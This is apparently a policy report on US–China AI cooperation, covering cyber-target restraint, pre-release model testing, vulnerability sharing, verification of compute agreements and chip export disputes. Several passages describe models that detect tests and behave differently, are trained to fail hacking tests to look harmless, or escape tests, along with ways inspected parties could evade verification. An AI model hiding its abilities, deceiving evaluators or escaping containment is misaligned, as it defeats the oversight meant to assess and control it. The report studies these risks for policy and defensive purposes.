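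The Trump administration's decision in August 2026 to recruit private companies to hack cybercriminals creates a similar complication. Uren thinks Qilin, a Russian-speaking group that claimed to have robbed an American law enforcement agency, would be a good first target. But gangs rent servers all over the world. If an American contractor broke into one in Shanghai, the Chinese police would correctly see it as an attack ordered by the US government. The US would do better to ask China to seize the server, at least when the gang also has Chinese victims.

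### Hospitals and financial systems

Both governments could also promise to leave certain targets alone. They could start from a UN experts' report of July 2015, which both welcomed in the Obama–Xi agreement. It says that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Volt Typhoon shows the gap in that wording, because a hacker who breaks into a power company's network and waits has not yet damaged anything.

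A promise about hospitals could ban disrupting their computer systems or ban breaking into them at all. The two militaries would give up little by agreeing not to disrupt hospitals, because shutting one down brings almost no advantage in war and would disgrace whoever did it. A ban on entry would protect patients better, because an intruder can crash a system by accident, but it would hinder intelligence work, since hospitals hold the medical records of officials and soldiers. The FBI alleges that customers of the QScan group used its tools against hospitals and also against financial institutions, whose records show who pays whom.

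Finance is perhaps a better subject than hospitals for an agreement to limit cyberattacks, because the damage would spread back to the attacker. Chinese institutions hold hundreds of billions of dollars in US government debt, and American companies depend on Chinese banks to pay suppliers. If someone corrupted the records of a large clearing house, neither country could be sure what it owned. A narrow rule against altering or destroying financial data would still allow both countries to read it.

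AI agents make a list of forbidden targets more useful. A human hacker who enters a hospital network by mistake may recognise it and leave, but an agent choosing its own route may not. Each military could build the list into its agents' controls. It would have a reason to do so even if the other did not, because an accidental attack on a hospital could start a crisis.

### Testing models before release

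Testing came closest to being on the official agenda. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November would cover advanced models "before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It might reduce accidents like the Hugging Face breach, but it would not limit anyone's attacks.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks such exchanges could make both countries safer without binding either. At a discussion reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested discussing how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that can contain a powerful model, and how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test.

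Sandbox designs are fairly safe to share, since they help a laboratory contain a model without making it better at hacking. Tests of hacking ability are riskier to share, because a developer could train a model on the questions to improve its skills, or train it to fail them so that it looks harmless. The two sides could describe how they build and score the tests while keeping the current questions secret.

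James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, and replied, "The short answer is no." He said that the sides have different ideas of the risk and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. His objection is a good one against limiting model capabilities, but it has little force against exchanging sandbox designs, because engineers can judge a design without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

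### Sharing software flaws

Finding and fixing software flaws would be the most useful kind of joint defence, and some of this already happens without an agreement. When Anthropic's Project Glasswing finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker fixes it, a hospital in Shanghai can install the same update as one in Chicago. This helps less with Chinese-made software, which the American project has less reason to examine.

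If an American laboratory found a serious flaw in Chinese hospital software, it would normally tell the maker privately, wait for a repair and publish the details later. But under rules in force since September 2021, a maker of network products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Repairs often take weeks, so the Chinese state, and possibly its hackers, would know about the flaw well before most users were safe. Research published in 2023 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that such reports were shared with bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security.

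Much software is built from the same free components, so a flaw in a Chengdu hospital's scheduling system might also exist in an Ohio hospital's. Warning the Chinese maker about the flaw could therefore end up exposing American hospitals.

The rules also forbid people in China to tell any foreign organisation except the product's maker about an unpublished flaw. A Chinese laboratory that found a flaw in Windows could tell Microsoft but not CISA or Anthropic. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too. Other Chinese companies have probably learned from this to report flaws to the ministry promptly.

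Beijing can fairly answer that Washington keeps software flaws secret too. American agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. In 2017, a flaw that the NSA had kept secret was leaked, and the WannaCry attack that followed hit British hospitals as well as Chinese universities and petrol stations. American companies, however, have no general duty to tell their government about an unpatched flaw within two days.

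The best compromise would be to send every report straight to whoever maintains the software, with no confidential exchange between the governments. For free components used in both countries, the maintainers could prepare the repair before telling commercial makers, so that the 48-hour clock would start only once the repair was ready. Both governments would lose some flaws they might have exploited. But capable models are making secret flaws less valuable, because a criminal with a downloaded model may find the same flaw a few months later.

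### What is left if the other side cheats

The two governments have few ways to check most of these promises, so it makes sense to judge each option by what happens to a government that keeps its word while the other does not.

| Option | Position of the government that keeps its word |
|---|---|
| Exchange of sandbox designs | Better off, because its own laboratories are safer |
| Reporting flaws to the software's maker | Usually better off, because its own users get the repair, though it loses a possible weapon |
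| Action against gangs that rob both countries | Better off, because there are fewer attacks on its own companies |
| Sharing the traces of a runaway agent | Slightly better off, if the warning prevents a crisis over its own agent |
| No disruption of hospitals or financial records | Still exposed, but has given up little of military value |
| Action against local gangs whose victims are abroad | Has spent police time for no return |
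| Sharing methods for detecting suspicious accounts | Worse off, because hackers and copiers know what to avoid |
| Confidential exchange of unrepaired flaws | Much worse off, because it has handed over weapons |
| No preparation for attacks in wartime | Much worse off if war comes |
| No spying | Much worse off at once |

The first four options could begin soon. In China Daily's account of the October discussion, Kyle Chan proposes a similar approach called "selective sharing", which could start with information that is already public. Such an exchange can work despite some dishonesty, because each side can stop if it gets nothing useful.

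The promise not to attack hospitals and financial systems is worth making even though it could fail. A government that broke it would do visible harm, and other countries would have a reason to join in punishing that government because their own patients or banks might be next. Account-detection methods and unfixed flaws should stay out of the talks for now.

The 2015 agreement would have a different place in this table for each country. The United States lost almost nothing when China cheated, because it had given up nothing it admitted to doing. China was giving up something valuable, so it kept its promise only while breaking it seemed likely to bring a serious penalty. Any new limit on state hacking would also depend on penalties. Washington would need one it was willing to use against Beijing, and Beijing would want one it could use against Washington.

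## What could be verified, and what could not

A government risks less by promising to give something up if it can find out in time that the other side is cheating. Verification, which means checking compliance without relying on the other side's word, is most promising for AI work that needs a large data centre and is of very little use against a hacker with a few rented chips.

| Promise | What an inspector would have to establish | Prospects |
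|---|---|---|
| No training runs above an agreed size | No group of thousands of chips did forbidden work, at a known site or a hidden one | Partial checks now; strong ones only after much more engineering |
| Tests before release | The tests were honest, and the company released the model it had tested | Fairly good, especially for open-weight models |
| Security of model weights | The company follows its security rules, and nobody has copied the files | Some of the rules; not the absence of theft |
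| Incident reporting | Nobody kept a serious incident quiet | Only where a victim or an insider can tell |
| Restraint in cyber operations | No agency, contractor or hired gang carried out a forbidden attack | Poor |

Rival governments have no track record of verifying AI agreements, so the evidence comes from proposed designs, small pilots and experience with arms control. The most detailed study is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND. It covers only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, because policing anything smaller could mean inspecting ordinary companies' machines and even home computers.

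Inspectors can measure less in AI than in a missile factory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of nuclear inspectors who could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. No instrument can similarly measure the harm an AI model could do. But inspectors can count chips and check what the chips are running, and most proposals start with those checks.

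| Method | Readiness | Cost in secrets | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections of data centres | Usable now, but labour-intensive | Moderate, since visitors see the equipment and layout | Doing the work elsewhere or between visits |
| Chip counts | Good for new chips, patchy for those already sold | Low | Keeping older chips off the list |
| Satellite and power data | Usable now for large sites | Very low for satellites, higher for electricity records | Small, buried or disguised sites |
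| Checks built into chips | Not yet trustworthy | Low if the hardware is secure, severe if it is not | Flaws in the hardware |
| Sampling of recorded computation | Unfinished research | Low if both sides guard the machines | Faked records, or violations too small to notice |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Usable at short notice | Moderate, unless questions stay within agreed limits | A small and loyal team |
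| Tests that do not reveal the model | Tried in a pilot | Low | Submitting a different model, or one that hides its abilities |

### Finding the data centres

A company that wanted to break a limit on training could use a data centre that inspectors know about or a secret one. It would choose whichever was less likely to get it caught, so strict inspections at known sites achieve little if hiding a site is easy.

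New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips and that only three companies make the special memory they need. Inspectors at fairly few factories could record each chip as it left and check that it arrived at a declared data centre. China's chip factories would have to admit inspectors too.

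Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but it identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can find such a cluster more easily if it is large. Researchers measure a cluster's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size.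 The threshold of about 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A large data centre draws steady power much as a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine does, and a very small data centre cannot be picked out from millions of medium-sized businesses. Inspectors would also need the local power companies to hand over the records.

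All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Experts disagree about how large a training run to forbid. Four proposals set caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, a factor of a thousand. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit that is enforceable by satellite today may soon be too high to prevent anything dangerous.

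A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this check as non-invasive. To cheat, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from somewhere else. The paper proposes using the method to enforce export controls, which could then serve as a trial for wider agreements. Beijing may be slow to accept a tool first proposed for enforcing export controls.

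### Checking the work at a known site

On-site inspections need the least preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, though they take many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers against the declared list and read the chips' activity logs, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed.

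Between visits, both countries could watch the fences and gates so nobody could carry chips in or out unseen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. The START nuclear treaty is a precedent for this kind of monitoring.

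Guards at the gate learn which chips are inside but not what the chips are doing. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues. *An International Agreement* calls for stronger measures to provide reasonable assurance, in some combination, such as tamper-proof cameras, inspectors on site and checks built into the chips.

Checks built into chips would give the clearest view. Many processors already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run. With further development, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model, so an inspector could verify this without seeing the model.

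The inspected company has the chips in its own building and as much time as it wants to attack them. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 flaws that Intel reported were discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type. Between the United States and China, the maker's nationality also matters, because American inspectors would hesitate to trust activity records from a Huawei chip, as would Chinese inspectors with an Nvidia chip. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

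Separate recording devices avoid some of these difficulties. Both countries could agree on a simple design, install the same device everywhere and take random units apart to look for hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checks, but it leaves the search for hidden chips to other methods. Power sensors could show that a cluster was using more electricity than its declared work needed, but precise results might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

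Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the recorded computation. If a company says it trained a model on certain data, repeating a few of the training steps should produce roughly the same result. The company would not want to hand over its data, so Baker and colleagues suggest a computer room that both sides guard. The inspecting country would supply and look after the machines. The inspected country would control the doors and cables and let out only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Researchers still need a reliable way to detect records faked to pass this test.

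### How many checks are enough

Rerunning everything would cost about as much as the original work, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips runs undeclared work. One random check misses it with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1 percent and n is 300, the chance of missing the cheat is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the chance of catching it is about 95 percent.

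| Share of chips on undeclared work | Chance of detection with 300 checks | With 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

If a fraction f of a data centre's chips are being used to break the rules, inspectors need about 3 ÷ f random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The size of the data centre hardly matters. When f is 1 percent, 300 checks work about as well among a million chips as among 10,000.

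The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many checks. It also assumes that the company cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose. Inspectors cannot sample chips in a hidden data centre, so more checks elsewhere will not find them.

False alarms make large samples harder to use. Suppose one compliant chip in 1,000 looks suspicious because of a fault or a careless record. Inspectors should then expect about three false alarms in 3,000 checks. If 0.1 percent of the chips were involved in cheating, they would also expect about three real cases, so each alarm would need investigating before anyone made an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, which could go through the incident channel.

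### What the staff know

Large training runs involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might reveal a violation, either deliberately or by accident in an interview. Inspectors could accept anonymous reports and meet employees regularly, so that a private conversation would not single anyone out. They could keep to a narrow list of questions to protect trade secrets.

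Relying on human witnesses needs no new technology, but nobody knows how reliable it would be. A government could hide forbidden work by giving it to a small, trusted group that it watched closely. Engineers in either country might also fear espionage charges for telling a rival's inspectors too much, so an agreement would have to make approved disclosures legal. Witnesses may also become scarcer as AI does more of the work. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI now writes most of the company's code.

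Both countries' intelligence agencies already look for violations without the other side's permission, and they would probably supply much of the evidence. But some of that work involves breaking into computers, which makes it an awkward way to check a promise about hacking.

### Testing a model without handing it over

Testing a model before release requires the developer and the tester to cooperate, but the developer will not give a foreign government the model's weights, and the tester wants to keep the test questions secret.

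A hardware feature called confidential computing is meant to protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. Each side supplies its material in encrypted form, and only a program that both have examined can use it. The program releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but Britain and Anthropic had no reason to attack each other's equipment. Between rival states, the method has the same weakness as other checks that rely on secure chips.

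The company could also pass the test with one model and release another. This is easy to detect with an open-weight model, such as one of Moonshot's. The tester records a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code calculated from its contents, and anyone who downloads the published version can check that its code matches. A swap is harder to detect with one of OpenAI's closed models, because customers never receive the file. A foreign government would need either trustworthy certificates from the company's chips or its own staff inside the data centre.

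Even an honest test of the right model can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. *Hardware-Level Governance* discusses a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest level includes continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who drew up the scale judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Rivals could share work on such tests, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in October. Verification equipment may be an even better subject for joint work, because a better power meter would not help either country build a stronger model. Baker and colleagues want recording devices to have open designs that both countries have examined and perhaps developed together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also guide evaders, but governments that keep the weaknesses secret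 may end up relying on equipment that does not work. The two countries could test the devices cheaply by installing them on a few hundred chips doing unimportant work and letting a team from each country try to cheat.

### Weights and incident reports

Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers would be well placed to reveal whether most employees follow security rules for model weights that affect their daily work, such as using approved devices or getting a second person's permission to open certain files. Monitoring devices could help check compliance with rules about how data moves inside a cluster.

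Stricter checks could weaken the security they are supposed to confirm. A network recorder is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have a key, and a Chinese inspector with such access to Anthropic's network would himself be a security problem. No inspection can prove that a thief has not already copied the weights, because a copy leaves the original file unchanged. More realistically, each government could check its own companies and tell the other what standard it applies, though each would then be relying on the other's word.

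Incident reports are difficult to verify because nobody has a list of every incident that companies should have reported. Each government could compare the warnings it received with the break-ins its own investigators had traced to the other country's laboratories. If Beijing had traced ten break-ins to American laboratories and Washington had reported eight of them, Chinese officials would have some idea of how far they could rely on American warnings. They would still not know about accidents that never reached China or that their investigators had failed to trace. Laboratory staff could reveal some of these, especially if the law protected whistleblowers.

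Baker and colleagues note that a host government can reasonably expect to discover a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one may suggest complicity. This inference would be unfair to the United States as long as companies there have no general duty to tell the government about their accidents.

### Why cyberattacks escape these methods

A cyberattack with a frontier model uses very little computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network cost about $50. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $50 pays for 20 hours on one chip. A training run on 5,000 chips for three months uses nearly 11 million chip-hours, about half a million times as much.

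If the attack runs on eight chips in a data centre with a million, f in the sampling formula is 0.0008 percent, and inspectors need about 375,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If those chips carry out the attack on only one day in a 30-day month, f becomes the attack's share of the month's computing time, and the number of checks rises to more than 11 million. The inspectors would also have to recognise the attack, which is difficult because a security company testing a client's network with permission may use exactly the same commands as an intruder.

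A hacker who has downloaded Kimi can run it on eight chips in an office instead of in a declared data centre. Eight chips don't need cooling towers, and only a few people may know about them. Two of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, checks built into chips and network recorders, might in principle track even small uses of a frontier model, for example if every copy stayed encrypted and could be decrypted only on monitored chips. This is no longer possible once a developer has published the weights.

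Looking at the AI services that companies sell to the public would not help much either. Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss private uses, including systems a government or company had set up for cyberattacks.

The remaining option is to count break-ins on victims' networks, as FireEye did after the 2015 agreement on trade secrets. This requires no access to Chinese computers, and it could show whether a promise not to attack hospitals was being kept. But it detects an attack only after the damage or theft, depends on identifying the attacker, and misses intruders who stay hidden, waiting for a war.

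Verification can still reduce cyber risk at an earlier stage, because developers have to train a powerful hacking model on a large cluster before anyone can misuse it on a small one. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that defenders can understand and use new abilities before they spread. They do not expect controls on computing to hold back any particular ability forever. A reliable test before an open release could give software makers a few more months to repair flaws.

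### Does verification have to come first?

Experts disagree about whether the two governments should make agreements before they can verify compliance. Supporters of verification worry that only one side would restrain itself. Baker and colleagues imagine a country that takes great care to stop its AI from helping terrorists while its rival does not. The careful country would still face terrorists using the rival's systems, and it would also have weakened its own industry. *Near-Term Verification Methods* likewise holds that agreements to coordinate safety measures would need credible monitoring to be effective.

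Others want to start with steps that nobody has to verify. At the October discussion reported by China Daily, Sheehan said the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings said an official dialogue would be valuable even if its content was limited at first, because approval from the top in China would allow people there to take part. Both hoped the November session would make the talks regular and give the two sides a way to communicate about cross-border incidents.

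Amodei's proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 combines the two approaches. He spoke by video at what Stanciuc describes as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. As Roytburg reports it, his plan started with small agreements, moved to verification and ended with a global alert system. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), he also wanted governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control.

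Most governments could easily support his suggested first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because they would give up so little. That is why it can come first, even though it would be about as hard to verify as a limit on hacking. A few people with a capable model might break the ban without a large cluster, and nobody could check that governments were complying.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. These interests are a good reason not to let the companies write the rules alone, but they do not make the proposal wrong.

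The political obstacles are larger. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the company wants an unprecedented arms control regime, which may be imperative but will be difficult to achieve. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that his country would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 next year. A US–China verification system would not need the global governance that Kratsios has ruled out, but it would require Trump to let Chinese inspectors, or Chinese-approved devices, into American data centres.

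Amodei is right to put verification before any serious commitment to limit training, because either country could lose a lot by stopping while the other secretly continued. Waiting for verification would be a mistake for the US–China incident channel, because agents are already escaping from tests and the receiving government can check a list of addresses against its own networks without inspecting the sender's data centres. Shared work on test methods can also start early, since a laboratory can try a method and see whether it works.

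Starting early on the recording devices would also give the governments more choices after a disaster. If Trump and Xi suddenly wanted to limit training next year, they could use satellites, site visits and interviews almost at once, but they would have to wait for millions of trusted recording devices if the design was still unfinished.

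## Chip access and risk management: two disputes that get mixed

A US rule that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American AI chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Two months earlier, Greer had said that chip controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, and the September texts that set up the AI dialogue do not include them. But the same few people handle both subjects, and Chinese officials often bring up chips when Washington raises safety.

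Advanced chips are scarce, so negotiations over them are mostly about who gets ahead. If Washington licenses another 100,000 chips for China, Chinese companies can train larger models sooner and the American lead shrinks. A warning about a runaway AI agent has almost no effect on that lead. It lets the government that receives it protect its hospitals, and the sender may avoid blame for an attack it didn't order.

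| | Chip access | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington wants | To keep its lead while American companies still earn money in China | Warnings of accidents, and powerful models kept away from criminals and terrorists |
| What Beijing wants | Fewer restrictions, without relying on a supplier that can cut it off | Safer networks at home and an equal say in the rules |
| Which office decides | Commerce issues American licences, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the latest rule; Beijing approves imports case by case | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks; neither government has said who will run the incident channel |
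| Is one side's gain the other's loss? | Mostly, though a sale also pays the American seller | Mostly not, though a warning can give away secrets |
| What counts as compliance | Permitted chips, in the agreed number and place, with the declared users | A prompt and honest warning, or a test done as promised |

A chip licence is a poor guide to a government's sincerity about AI safety. Washington might approve one only because it wants Nvidia to make money in China, and a government that sold China no chips could still report its accidents honestly. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) nevertheless calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Chip sales are easier to check than safety records because officials can count chips, while a government can hide its accidents.

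### What Chinese companies may buy

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent confirmed this after the Shenzhen summit and credited Trump's "very firm line".

Until January 2026, American officials started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence for the H200. Under the rule published that month in the Federal Register (2026), they consider each application separately if the seller meets certain conditions. These include:

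- The sale will not delay any American customer's order.
- China and Macau together get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of each shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer screens remote users, and the application lists those from China and seven other places.

Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China, despite US approvals. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. In July, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reuters reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had since received about 10,000 each (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*,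 2026). Later that month, Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

Bessent blames a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies while China builds its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. China is buying more domestic chips, which made up more than 41 percent of its AI accelerator shipments in 2025, according to Fudan's figures.

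But Beijing approves H200 deliveries one by one, and Chinese companies must keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gave an estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, equal to the full May allowance of eight companies. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast, because that many chips would be worth well over $10 billion. Even if only a tenth as many were waiting, that would suggest Chinese companies want more H200s than Beijing lets in.

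Beijing has several reasons to be reluctant to import H200 chips. Fudan's account mentions fears that someone could tamper with the chips or add a backdoor while they pass through the United States for testing, as well as resentment at paying the US government a share of the sales revenue. Imported H200s also take sales from Huawei.

### What they may rent

A company that cannot import a chip can use one in another country over the internet. Asia Times (2026) lists smuggling and training in Southeast Asian data centres among the ways Chinese companies have coped with American controls. The November rule is the US government's attempt to stop this remote use.

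According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Linked sites count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large Chinese customer's chips among several buildings to stay under it. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

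Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because US officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls and normally writes the rules. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the remote-access rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chips, though after Shenzhen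 he said they were both committed to following Trump's instructions.

The Treasury's role makes it harder to keep chips out of the AI dialogue. Bessent's department has just helped write the chip rules, so He Lifeng has strong reason to raise chips when the two discuss runaway agents, and Bessent has some power to offer concessions.

### The accusation of copying

The governments also disagree about access to the models. On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory. In its title, the agencies accuse Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American companies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models each company targeted.

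According to the Associated Press, the agencies believe that the copying began by late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They say the companies sent requests by several routes to get around access restrictions. The companies also allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had made 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. American companies can count the requests on their own servers, so these figures are fairly good evidence of how much copying took place. It is harder to establish who was behind each account, and harder still to establish what officials in Beijing knew.

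Two Chinese ministries replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also called distillation a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies had distilled Chinese models.

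The Commerce Ministry mainly denied that distillation is wrong. The American agencies partly agree, since their advisory accepts it as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, so the dispute is about permission. Xinhua's report of the ministry's statement includes no response to the alleged evasion of access restrictions.

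The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies over distillation. In the same statement, it offered constructive talks on AI risk on the basis of equality. The New York session went ahead despite the public accusation.

Distillation also bears on safety. In an April memo, the White House claimed that copied models can lose the original's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A developer could then copy Claude's skill at finding software flaws without its refusals to help criminals. The two governments could discuss what safeguards a finished model should have without first agreeing on whether its developer had copied another model.

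### Restricting China while asking for its help

A China Daily editorial on 12 November accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China. The Commerce Ministry makes the broader charge that the United States wants a monopoly on computing power and data. On this view, if the United States holds safety talks but keeps the restrictions, it is asking China to help manage a technology while denying it full access.

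The United States can restrict China's access to chips and still negotiate with it on AI risk. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies embargoed advanced technology for the Soviet bloc while Washington and Moscow ran a hotline and negotiated limits on missiles. The Soviet Union had a reason to avoid nuclear war whether or not it could buy American computers. Similarly, China has a reason to keep runaway AI agents out of its hospitals' computer systems, whatever chips it can buy.

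Beijing's complaint is more persuasive when Americans present safety as a reason to hold China back. In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI down while keeping the chip restrictions, which Global Times called a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the safety proposals were another way of keeping China behind. Amodei could answer that slowing down would be reckless if a rival kept going. Both concerns are sensible, which is one reason to begin with accident warnings that don't slow anyone down.

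US officials argue that the American lead offers protection, because if American laboratories reach a dangerous ability first, they can warn software makers before others have it. According to Fudan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could reverse-engineer it and overtake the United States.

A lead over China gives defenders time, but it also means that American laboratories tend to have new kinds of accident first. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and a longer lead would have prevented neither breach. On the day of the advisory, Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Even if he is right, a criminal could still attack a hospital with a model weaker than America's best, as long as it can get past the hospital's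 defences.

### Whether to hold talks at all

In *Xi Comes to Washington*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Harding (2026) warned before the September summit that the United States should not trade lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. He opposes more exports of high-end chips and any weakening of controls on chipmaking equipment. He also doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would restrain China much.

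Harding prefers to judge China by whether it keeps the promises it has already made. He cites reports that it was slow to buy American soybeans and that its deal for Boeing aircraft was in trouble. He also fears a "stability" in which Washington holds back while China keeps up its pressure.

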